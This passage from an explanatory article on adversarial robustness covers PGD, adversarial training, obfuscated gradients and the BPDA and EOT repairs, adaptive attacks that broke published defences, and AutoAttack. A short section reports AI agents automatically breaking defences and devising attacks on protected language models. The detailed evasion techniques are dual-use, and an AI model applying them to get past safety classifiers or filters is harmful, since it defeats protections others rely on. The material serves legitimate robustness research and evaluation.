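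If none of the 100,000 runs reached an unusually high peak, then the chance that a single PGD run from a random start reaches one is probably below 0.003%. A tall, narrow peak could still exist, as the MIT team acknowledged. An attacker who chooses starting points better, or who doesn't follow gradients at all, might find it.

The runs may cluster because the peaks are equally high, but they may also cluster because the same obstacle, such as a vanishing gradient, stopped all of them. Ten images are also a small sample.

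As further evidence, the team showed that networks trained against PGD also resisted other attacks. But most of the white-box attacks they tested were variants of PGD, including the one that used Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, so evidence from different methods had to come from other researchers.

### Robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, the team trained a small network with two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image), using 40 PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet, a much deeper network, with its layers widened tenfold, using a budget of 8 levels out of 255. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks under white-box attacks on the 10,000 test images.

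| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |
| PGD on the margin loss (40 steps on MNIST, 30 on CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 46.8% |

When trained only on unaltered images, the same MNIST network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step. The accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network, trained the same way, fell from 95.2% to 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on unaltered MNIST images, but reduced it by about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

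More thorough attacks caused noticeably more errors. On MNIST, going from one run of 40 steps to 20 runs of 100 steps made the network misclassify another 390 images. Restarts helped even though different runs ended with similar losses, presumably because a slightly higher loss is enough to flip the label of an image near the boundary. On CIFAR-10, an evaluator who used nothing stronger than FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least 10 points. Mądry and colleagues considered the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

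Black-box attacks reduced accuracy less. When the team computed PGD perturbations on a separately trained copy of the robust CIFAR-10 network, the target classified 64.2% of the images correctly. When the copy was normally trained, the target classified 86.0% correctly, hardly worse than on clean images. The attack therefore worked much better with a surrogate trained the same way as the target than with one that only shared its architecture.

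### Larger networks and one-step training

A robust classifier has to put each training image, and every permitted variation of it, on the correct side of a boundary. The permitted variations form a box around each image, and bending the boundary around all of these boxes is harder than separating the images alone. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robustness to need more capacity, meaning larger networks.

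On MNIST they began with a tiny network, with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned nothing useful from PGD training and gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify digits accurately from unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 the team compared a standard ResNet with the version ten times as wide:

| Training images | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
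|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Unaltered | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. It had a much larger effect on the training images, where Mądry and colleagues reported an average loss under attack of 1.11 for the standard network and 0.02 for the wide one. A loss of 0.02 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class, so the wide network had learned to resist the attack almost perfectly on those images, but it still failed on more than half of new ones. Fitting the attacked images clearly required capacity, but capacity alone did not make the robustness carry over to new images.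 In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) count this kind of overfitting among the persistent faults of adversarial training. Networks have since grown much larger, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists CIFAR-10 models with about 66% robust accuracy.

The FGSM rows show why the choice of attack matters in training. The wide network trained on FGSM images classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM, more than the 90.3% it got right on clean images, but none under PGD. FGSM produces only one perturbation for a given network and image, and it computes that perturbation from the correct label. The network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation, an effect known as label leaking. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes a related failure, in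 which training lowers the loss by shaping the network's gradients so that the one-step attack produces easy examples.

Adding a random start before the FGSM step did not expose the problem, since the wide network still scored 95.0%. An evaluator who used only one-step attacks would have concluded that this network was the most robust. For small budgets the loss is closer to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD, and one-step training is more reasonable.

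### The public challenges

The team invited other researchers to fool its networks. In *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), contestants received the training code and the network's design but not its weights. They had to submit altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.3. The team also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights so contestants could later check that the network hadn't changed.

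The best of the team's opening entries, in June 2017, lowered the network's accuracy to 96.08%. Florian Tramèr, who submitted two attacks, lowered it to 93.54% by running PGD against three copies that he had adversarially trained. The winning entry, AdvGAN, used a neural network that generates perturbations and lowered accuracy to 92.76%. In three and a half months, no black-box attack lowered accuracy as much as the team's strongest white-box attack did.

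In October 2017 the team released the weights, and in November it opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. The best opening entry, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, left the network with 89.62% accuracy. By August 2021 the specialists' best attack had lowered this to 88.00%, breaking only 162 more images than PGD had at the start. The team stopped accepting submissions in May 2022.

That is good evidence for PGD as a measure of this network's robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, and far better evidence than the clustering of losses. But PGD wasn't quite the strongest first-order attack. A 2018 entry that also used gradients, but chose the best target label for each image, lowered the network's accuracy to 88.85%. Restarting PGD lowered accuracy by more than any of the cleverer attacks lowered it further, since a single 100-step run had left it at 92.52%.

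*CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the same rules, except that attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. No outside contestant beat the team's own best black-box entry, which reduced the model's accuracy to 63.39%. After the team released the weights in December 2017, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%. PGD with ten restarts lowered it to 45.21%, and by August 2018 a different attack had lowered it to 44.71%.

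Both contests limited contestants to the ℓ∞ norm that the team had used in training. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. Their attack changed some pixels by much more than 0.3 but kept the overall change small. The images transferred to the robust MNIST network with little visible distortion. The contest rules would have excluded them, but they are not obviously harder for a real attacker to use.

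### The claim of ℓ2 robustness on MNIST

In early versions of their paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that the MNIST network also resisted changes bounded in the ℓ2 norm, although they had trained it only against ℓ∞ changes. Its accuracy under PGD remained good even with an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 black pixels fully white. The team noted that such changes could confuse a person too. If a network still classifies images correctly when people can't, it is more likely that the attack failed to find changes that would fool the network than that the network became robust.

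The team had already found the probable cause by inspecting the network's weights. The first layer had 32 filters but used only 3. Each of those scaled the value of a single pixel, subtracted a constant and output zero if the result was negative. In effect, the network had learned to ignore every pixel below a certain brightness.

This is an effective defence against small ℓ∞ changes. If the cutoff is 0.5, for example, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black background pixel only from 0 to 0.3, which the filter still turns into zero. Accuracy dropped sharply just above the training budget, as one would expect if the cutoffs were tuned to 0.3.

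An ℓ2 attacker can get past the filter by concentrating the budget on a few pixels and pushing them over the cutoff. PGD has trouble finding this attack because a small change to a pixel below the cutoff doesn't affect the output. The gradient there is zero, so PGD can't use it to choose which pixels to raise. A random start doesn't help much either, since a budget of 4.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by only 0.16. Because the network masks the gradients that PGD needs, it can withstand PGD without being robust to ℓ2 changes.

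In a later revision, Mądry and colleagues withdrew the claim. They added a decision-based attack, which uses only the network's labels and not its gradients, and showed that the network was much more fragile than PGD had suggested. They said the threshold filters were the likely reason. The network was still more robust to ℓ2 changes than a normally trained one. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) tested the same defence under several norms and also concluded that MNIST was "far from being solved".

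Training a network against several kinds of attack can still lead it to mask its gradients. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network against first-order ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes). The network appeared to resist all three, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. It had learned to resist ℓ∞ changes and to mask its gradients from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Researchers had thought that training against strong first-order attacks would prevent this.

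*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) goes further and argues that the MIT method in general produces gradients overfitted to PGD. It illustrates this with a network trained on artificial two-dimensional data, which is weak evidence about image classifiers. For the ℓ∞ norm, the white-box leaderboard is evidence against the claim, since years of attacks other than plain PGD gained so little. The ℓ2 result is a firm counterexample to the broader reading of the conjecture. When PGD finds no damaging change, one may still exist, even if the people who proposed the test trained the network with PGD.

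### Why the field adopted PGD

Despite these limits, PGD had a combination of practical advantages that no rival matched. It needs only the gradient, which every deep learning library computes, and a projection that takes one line of code for the common norms. It works with any differentiable loss and any network, so researchers can test a new defence without redesigning the attack. It also takes little compute, and evaluators can strengthen the test by adding steps and restarts.

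Researchers also use the same loop to train networks, which probably did as much to establish PGD as its strength as an attack. A researcher with a new defence needed something to compare it with, and the MIT team had published code, networks and scores. Reviewing the field a year later, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* called the MIT team's defence the only one "shown to be somewhat robust". Latorre and colleagues corrected the theory behind adversarial training with PGD in 2023, but still described the method as the "gold standard" for making networks robust.

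## Defences that PGD wrongly passed as robust

After the MIT experiments, researchers who proposed a new defence usually reported its accuracy under PGD or a similar iterated attack. Many reported high accuracy, but other researchers then broke the same defences with changes that stayed within the stated budgets and that the original tests had missed.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that a defence succeeds only if no attack within the threat model works. A failed PGD run is therefore evidence of robustness only if PGD would probably have found a damaging change if one existed. That depends on whether the gradient points towards such changes.

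### How a defence can hide its gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design, and identified three forms of it. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, as the MIT team's MNIST network did for ℓ2 changes.

Some defences include a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. But if the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attacker who can change each one by up to 8/255 can push about 44% of them across a rounding boundary. Each of those rounded values then changes by 0.14, more than four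 times the attacker's limit.

Other defences use randomness, for example by resizing the image by a random amount before classifying it. The attacker computes the gradient for one random draw, but the defence makes a new draw the next time it processes the image, so a step that helped with the first draw may not help with the second.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long computation, such as repeatedly feeding a network's output back into it. They are then little use to PGD for choosing a step. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the stages together, so if each of 50 stages contributes a factor of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵, and if each contributes 1.5, it is about 600 million.

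### Two repairs for a misleading gradient

Athalye and colleagues developed the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for steps without a useful derivative. The attacker runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces each such step with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

Many defences clean up the image with some function g and then apply an ordinary classifier f. Cleaning barely alters a normal image, so g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

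∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the rounding example, a pixel value of 0.48 rounds to 0.43, and any value above 0.50 rounds to 0.57. The true gradient at 0.48 is zero. If the classifier's loss rises with the rounded value, BPDA gives a positive gradient instead, and PGD raises the pixel value. With a step size of 0.01, the pixel value reaches 0.51 on the third step, and the rounded value jumps to 0.57. The total change of 0.03 is within the budget of 8/255.

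BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because its approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step. Athalye's team found that the simpler method of using the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker against one defence and useless against another.

For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation of the image, then

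∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ the average of ∇ₓ f(t(x)) over k random draws

Suppose five draws give gradients of 3, −1, 2, −2 and 3 for one pixel value. An attack using a single draw would change the value in the wrong direction two times in five, but the average is 1, so an attack using the average raises it. Averaging over k draws takes k times as much computation per step. Athalye and colleagues don't count that extra computation as protection, since a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds to succeed instead of one.

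### The defences of ICLR 2018

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, the team examined papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and selected the nine that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, under each paper's own threat model.

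The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attacks. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows don't rank the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from patches of clean images | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
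| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off parts of the network | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images with unusual distances to their neighbours inside the network | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | BPDA | 9% |
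| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest output of an image generator | BPDA | 55% |

The original tests of the random defences had been weak. Stochastic activation pruning had been tested only against one-step attacks. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing, reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and called an attack that averaged over more of the randomness "computationally impossible". Athalye's team ran that attack and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an image as broken only if the defence misclassified it all ten times they tried it.

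Defense-GAN was the one defence that the team broke only partially. They first searched the generator's outputs directly for images that fooled the classifier, which avoids differentiating through the defence's long search for the output closest to its input. They found such images for every test digit they attacked. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged, so the classifier would still misclassify them, but the real one searches imprecisely and often changes them enough to undo the attack. BPDA on the real defence succeeded 45% of the time. Part of the remaining accuracy therefore comes from the imprecise search, which is a poor basis for a security claim.

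The two defences without obfuscated gradients were the MIT team's adversarial training and a closely related method. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed figure.

Adding a gradient-masking step to adversarial training could even make a network less robust. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples" reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% of adversarial training alone. The network had trained against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding, so its training did not include the perturbations that a stronger attack would find.

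### Thirteen defences after the warning

Researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are redesigned for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke all of them, even though almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

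The new attacks used known techniques and were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Those papers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had stopped their attacks too soon. One defence combined several networks and trained them to disagree about the wrong classes. In its original evaluation, it reached 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. PGD ran for only 10 steps, each one tenth of the budget, which is too few to cross from one edge of the budget to the other.

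Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three runs per image to 7%. They fooled the classifier on the remaining images with a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the classifier's decision boundary towards the original.

Another defence masked gradients on purpose. It kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image made the output jump. This was meant to stop gradient-based attacks, and the reported accuracy under attack was 50% when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr's team smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

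### A detector that PGD's own success gave away

The clearest failure of the loss function came from *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 paper that proposed a detector for adversarial examples. Its authors assumed that random noise disturbs the network's scores more for an adversarial example than for an ordinary image. The detector works as follows:

1. Compute the logits z(x) and note the predicted class.
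2. Measure the predicted class's lead over each other class.
3. Add random noise to the image many times and compute the average lead over each class under noise.
4. Reject the image if any lead drops by more than a threshold, set so that the detector rejects only a fixed share of ordinary images.

The invented numbers below show why the usual attacks fail. They track the predicted class's lead over one other class, with a threshold of 2.

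| Image | Lead | Average lead under noise | Drop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 5 | 4 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 | Rejected |
| PGD with EOT | 30 | 25 | 5 | Rejected |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | Rejected |
| Logit matching | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Accepted |

PGD on the cross-entropy loss keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead that noise can then greatly reduce. The Carlini–Wagner attack has the opposite problem. It minimises the change to the image, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily returns the image to its true class. The defence's original evaluation also combined PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong label more stable under noise but still gives it too much confidence.

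Tramèr and colleagues kept PGD and changed the loss. They picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same logits:

minimise ‖z(x + δ) − z(xₜ)‖₂² over all permitted δ

The classifier then gives the attacked image the wrong label, with the same confidence as for an ordinary image. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the original paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise and needs more computation caught 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many ordinary images. When the attack also averaged the logit-matching loss over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the rate for ordinary images.

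Gradient masking played little part in this failure. PGD optimised its loss well, but a higher loss made the image easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss "consistent" if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and cross-entropy is not consistent against this detector. EOT did not help in the original evaluation because it averaged the wrong loss. The new attack might fail if the detector used an adversarially trained classifier, since matching another image's logits is harder on such networks, but Tramèr and colleagues did not test this.

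### Warning signs in an evaluation

Some test results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues list several of them:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one. The iterated attack has probably become stuck, since it could have taken the same single step.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. For the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding, the original paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack but 67% under perturbations transferred from another network.
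- Random noise finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. A few thousand random tries per image pushed one of the thirteen defences below 50% accuracy on MNIST, although PGD had seemed ineffective.
- An unlimited budget leaves some accuracy. The attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so the attack should always succeed in the end. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image grey, yet another of the thirteen papers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.
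- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success. Every change allowed by the smaller budget is still allowed.
- Doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy. The attack had not finished.

An adaptive attack that does no better than an attack designed without knowledge of the defence is also suspicious. Tramèr's team noticed this in a defence that mixes each image with random others before classifying it. Its reported accuracy under an adaptive attack was about 57%. When the team ran PGD through the whole mixing process, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence.

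For random defences, the guidelines suggest first holding the randomness fixed. If the attack still fails, something else is blocking it. The guidelines also recommend counting an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose each of two attacks breaks 30 of 100 correctly classified images, and no image is broken by both. Reporting either attack alone gives 70% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 40%.

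These checks can reveal a flawed test, but passing them doesn't prove that a test is sound. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", and note that the MIT team's defence, one of the strongest known at the time, did not meet every item. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in the published results for *The Odds are Odd*, partly because the paper reported little beyond detection rates.

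A proof of robustness avoids the problem of weak attacks, and the guidelines recommend proofs where they are available. But in 2019 the provable methods usually required specially designed networks and guaranteed far less robustness than the best unproven defences appeared to have. A proof also covers only the images someone has checked.

Published code and trained weights make it easier for others to find mistakes. Without them, rebuilding the defences for the ICLR 2018 study took five times as long as attacking them, according to the guidelines.

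### Can AI agents break defences unaided?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed program, including AutoAttack, the automated set of attacks that researchers now use for benchmarks. It applies less strongly to an AI agent that can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

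Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether AI agents can break defences. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code, chose 211 distinct ones, and got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use similar ideas but have clean, simple code. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed versions of the images within a standard perturbation budget. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its value on clean images, so an attack can succeed without breaking the defence completely.

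The team's agent used a language model to write and run code in four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, attacking it with FGSM and extending the attack to PGD. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent ran 31 of the 51 research defences correctly and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11, or about 21% of the 51. Software problems caused much of the difficulty, and none of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. The models also never found the right fix when obfuscated gradients sent PGD in a useless direction, even though researchers had published the standard fixes years earlier.

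The final version of the benchmark paper reports higher success rates. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4, a later Anthropic model, broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the course exercises. Several agents together broke 37% of the defences and 87% of the exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises, almost as many as Opus 4, but only 13% of the research defences. Success on tidy exercises is therefore a poor guide to success on research code. These scores come from models released by mid-2025 and probably understate what newer ones can do.

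By March 2026, agents had also devised white-box attacks on protected language models that were stronger than the existing automated methods. *Claudini (2026)* describes this work and proposes such automated attacks as the "minimum bar" for testing defences. People had given the agents a library of more than 30 earlier methods and a script that scored each attempt. Attacks on text swap words or characters instead of adjusting pixel values, and the results don't show how well the same agents would do against image defences.

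## AutoAttack and RobustBench: PGD made automatic

In most cases, researchers broke a defence by studying it and adapting an attack to it by hand. Few people who propose or review a defence have time for that. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run on a new defence without tuning, because papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines still got their evaluations wrong. They changed PGD so that it sets its own step size, gave it a second loss function and combined it with two attacks of other kinds to make AutoAttack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

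### Why PGD depends on its settings

Standard PGD uses a fixed step size, although its results depend heavily on that size, and it does not adapt to the total number of steps. A run of 1,000 steps begins the same way as a run of 10, and most of the extra steps achieve nothing once the loss has levelled off. The number of steps in a published evaluation is therefore a poor measure of the attack's strength.

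PGD doesn't check its progress either, so if it starts jumping back and forth between two points, it keeps doing so until the steps run out.

### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

Auto-PGD starts with long steps, which explore the whole perturbation budget, and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of steps. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Set the step size to 2ε, enough to carry a pixel value from one edge of an ℓ∞ budget to the other.
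2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current point xᵏ, including the projection, and call the result z.
3. Move three quarters of the way to z, add a quarter of the previous move, and project again.
4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size.
6. After halving it, go back to the best point and continue from there.

With P for the projection, the third step is

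xᵏ⁺¹ = P(xᵏ + 0.75(z − xᵏ) + 0.25(xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹))

The last term is called momentum. It keeps some of the previous direction, which steadies the search while the steps are long.

At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size wasn't halved there. The second condition catches cycles that the first would miss. For example, if the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and falls back to its starting value on the fourth, 75% of the steps raise the loss but the best loss doesn't improve.

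The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is shorter than the last by 3% of the total, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If Auto-PGD halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final step size is ε/128. In a run of 1,000 steps, the checkpoints are ten times as far apart, so Auto-PGD explores for longer before the step size becomes small.

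In the two-pixel example, PGD with a step size of 0.04 ended up alternating between (0.60, 0.44) and (0.60, 0.40). Because the loss is 0.596 at both points, Auto-PGD's rule would halve the step size to 0.02 and return to the best point, (0.60, 0.44). Ignoring momentum, the next step lowers x₂ to 0.42 while projection holds x₁ at 0.60. This reaches the optimum, where the loss is 0.60. If the label flipped only at a loss above 0.598, fixed-step PGD would have failed to flip it, and the image would have wrongly counted as robust.

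Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using the same number of steps for every attack. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD left lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the models where it did worse had masked gradients, and on those PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε. On average, Auto-PGD left 54.00% robust accuracy, slightly below the 54.84% left by the version of PGD that most often did best. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is that users don't have to tune the step size.

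### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

The choice of loss made a bigger difference. If pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i and zᵢ is that class's score, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for correct class y is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over the wrong classes

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms are nearly zero. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient alone wouldn't stop it. But computers round extremely small numbers to zero, and a zero gradient gives the attack no direction to move in.

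Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 is enough to cause this. The order of the scores stays the same, so every label does too, but the probabilities move much closer to 0 and 1. Croce and Hein showed the reverse on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant, even though the same altered images would fool the network with or without the division.

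Carlini and Wagner's margin loss avoids the vanishing probabilities, but its value still grows with the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference between scores. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change either difference. Multiplying every score by a constant multiplies both differences by that constant, so their ratio stays the same. The invented scores below show this for four classes, with the correct class first.

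| Scores | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 4, 1 | 0.13 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 900, 700, 400, 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.4 |
| 7.5, 8, 4, 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In the first row, the DLR loss is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 4), and in the second it is −(900 − 700)/(900 − 400). The last row shows a successful attack on the first network, where the wrong class has the highest score and the loss is positive. While the network still classifies the input correctly, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it rises as the top two scores approach each other and stay well above the third.

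Averaged over the 43 models, the PGD version that most often did best left 54.84% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Switching the loss lowered accuracy by more than four points, whereas automatic step sizes had lowered it by less than one. Auto-PGD with DLR brought the average down to 48.53%. The plain margin loss did nearly as well on average, but it left accuracy 21 points higher than DLR on one model and never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

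A targeted version replaces the highest score among the wrong classes with the score of a chosen class. Its denominator subtracts the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores instead of the third-highest. With the original denominator, an attack aimed at the third-ranked class would have a constant loss of −1, so its gradient would be zero.

Both versions require more than two classes. A filter with only two outputs, "allowed" and "disallowed", has no third score, so testing it requires a different loss.

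### Four attacks in one test

AutoAttack runs two forms of Auto-PGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the targeted DLR loss. The targeted form targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Each run takes 100 steps.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. At each step it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards that boundary. It uses gradients of the class scores rather than of a loss built on probabilities, and often still works where cross-entropy gradients have vanished.

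The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't affect it. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve the attack, judging by the resulting scores, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. It is usually the weakest of the four on an ordinary adversarially trained network.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. To save time, RobustBench runs the attacks in sequence, trying each one only on images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

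### Retesting published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers reported. (The introduction to Croce and Hein's paper mentions two exceptions, but the results show only one.) The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. The exception's robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.81% in its original paper, which used a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

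The table compares the robust accuracy of five of the models under each attack. All are CIFAR-10 models except the MIT team's MNIST network.

| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| MIT, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
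| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Adversarial Interpolation Training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The MIT team's CIFAR-10 network lost 3 points of accuracy, falling to 44.04%. The best specialist attack in the team's own contest had left it at 44.71%. On MNIST, the attack that doesn't use gradients did best, which fits the team's earlier finding that the network's threshold filters block gradients for dark pixels.

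Adversarial Interpolation Training had appeared to beat the MIT method by more than 20 points, but turned out to be less robust. The third row is the defence with the vanishing gradients. Auto-PGD left its accuracy almost twice as high with cross-entropy as with DLR, although both versions used the same rule for the step size. The last row is the defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer, and FAB left its accuracy exactly where it was on clean images.

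Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most dependable single attack. Its largest gap behind the best attack on any one model was under 12 points, compared with 89 for cross-entropy, 59 for FAB and 70 for Square Attack.

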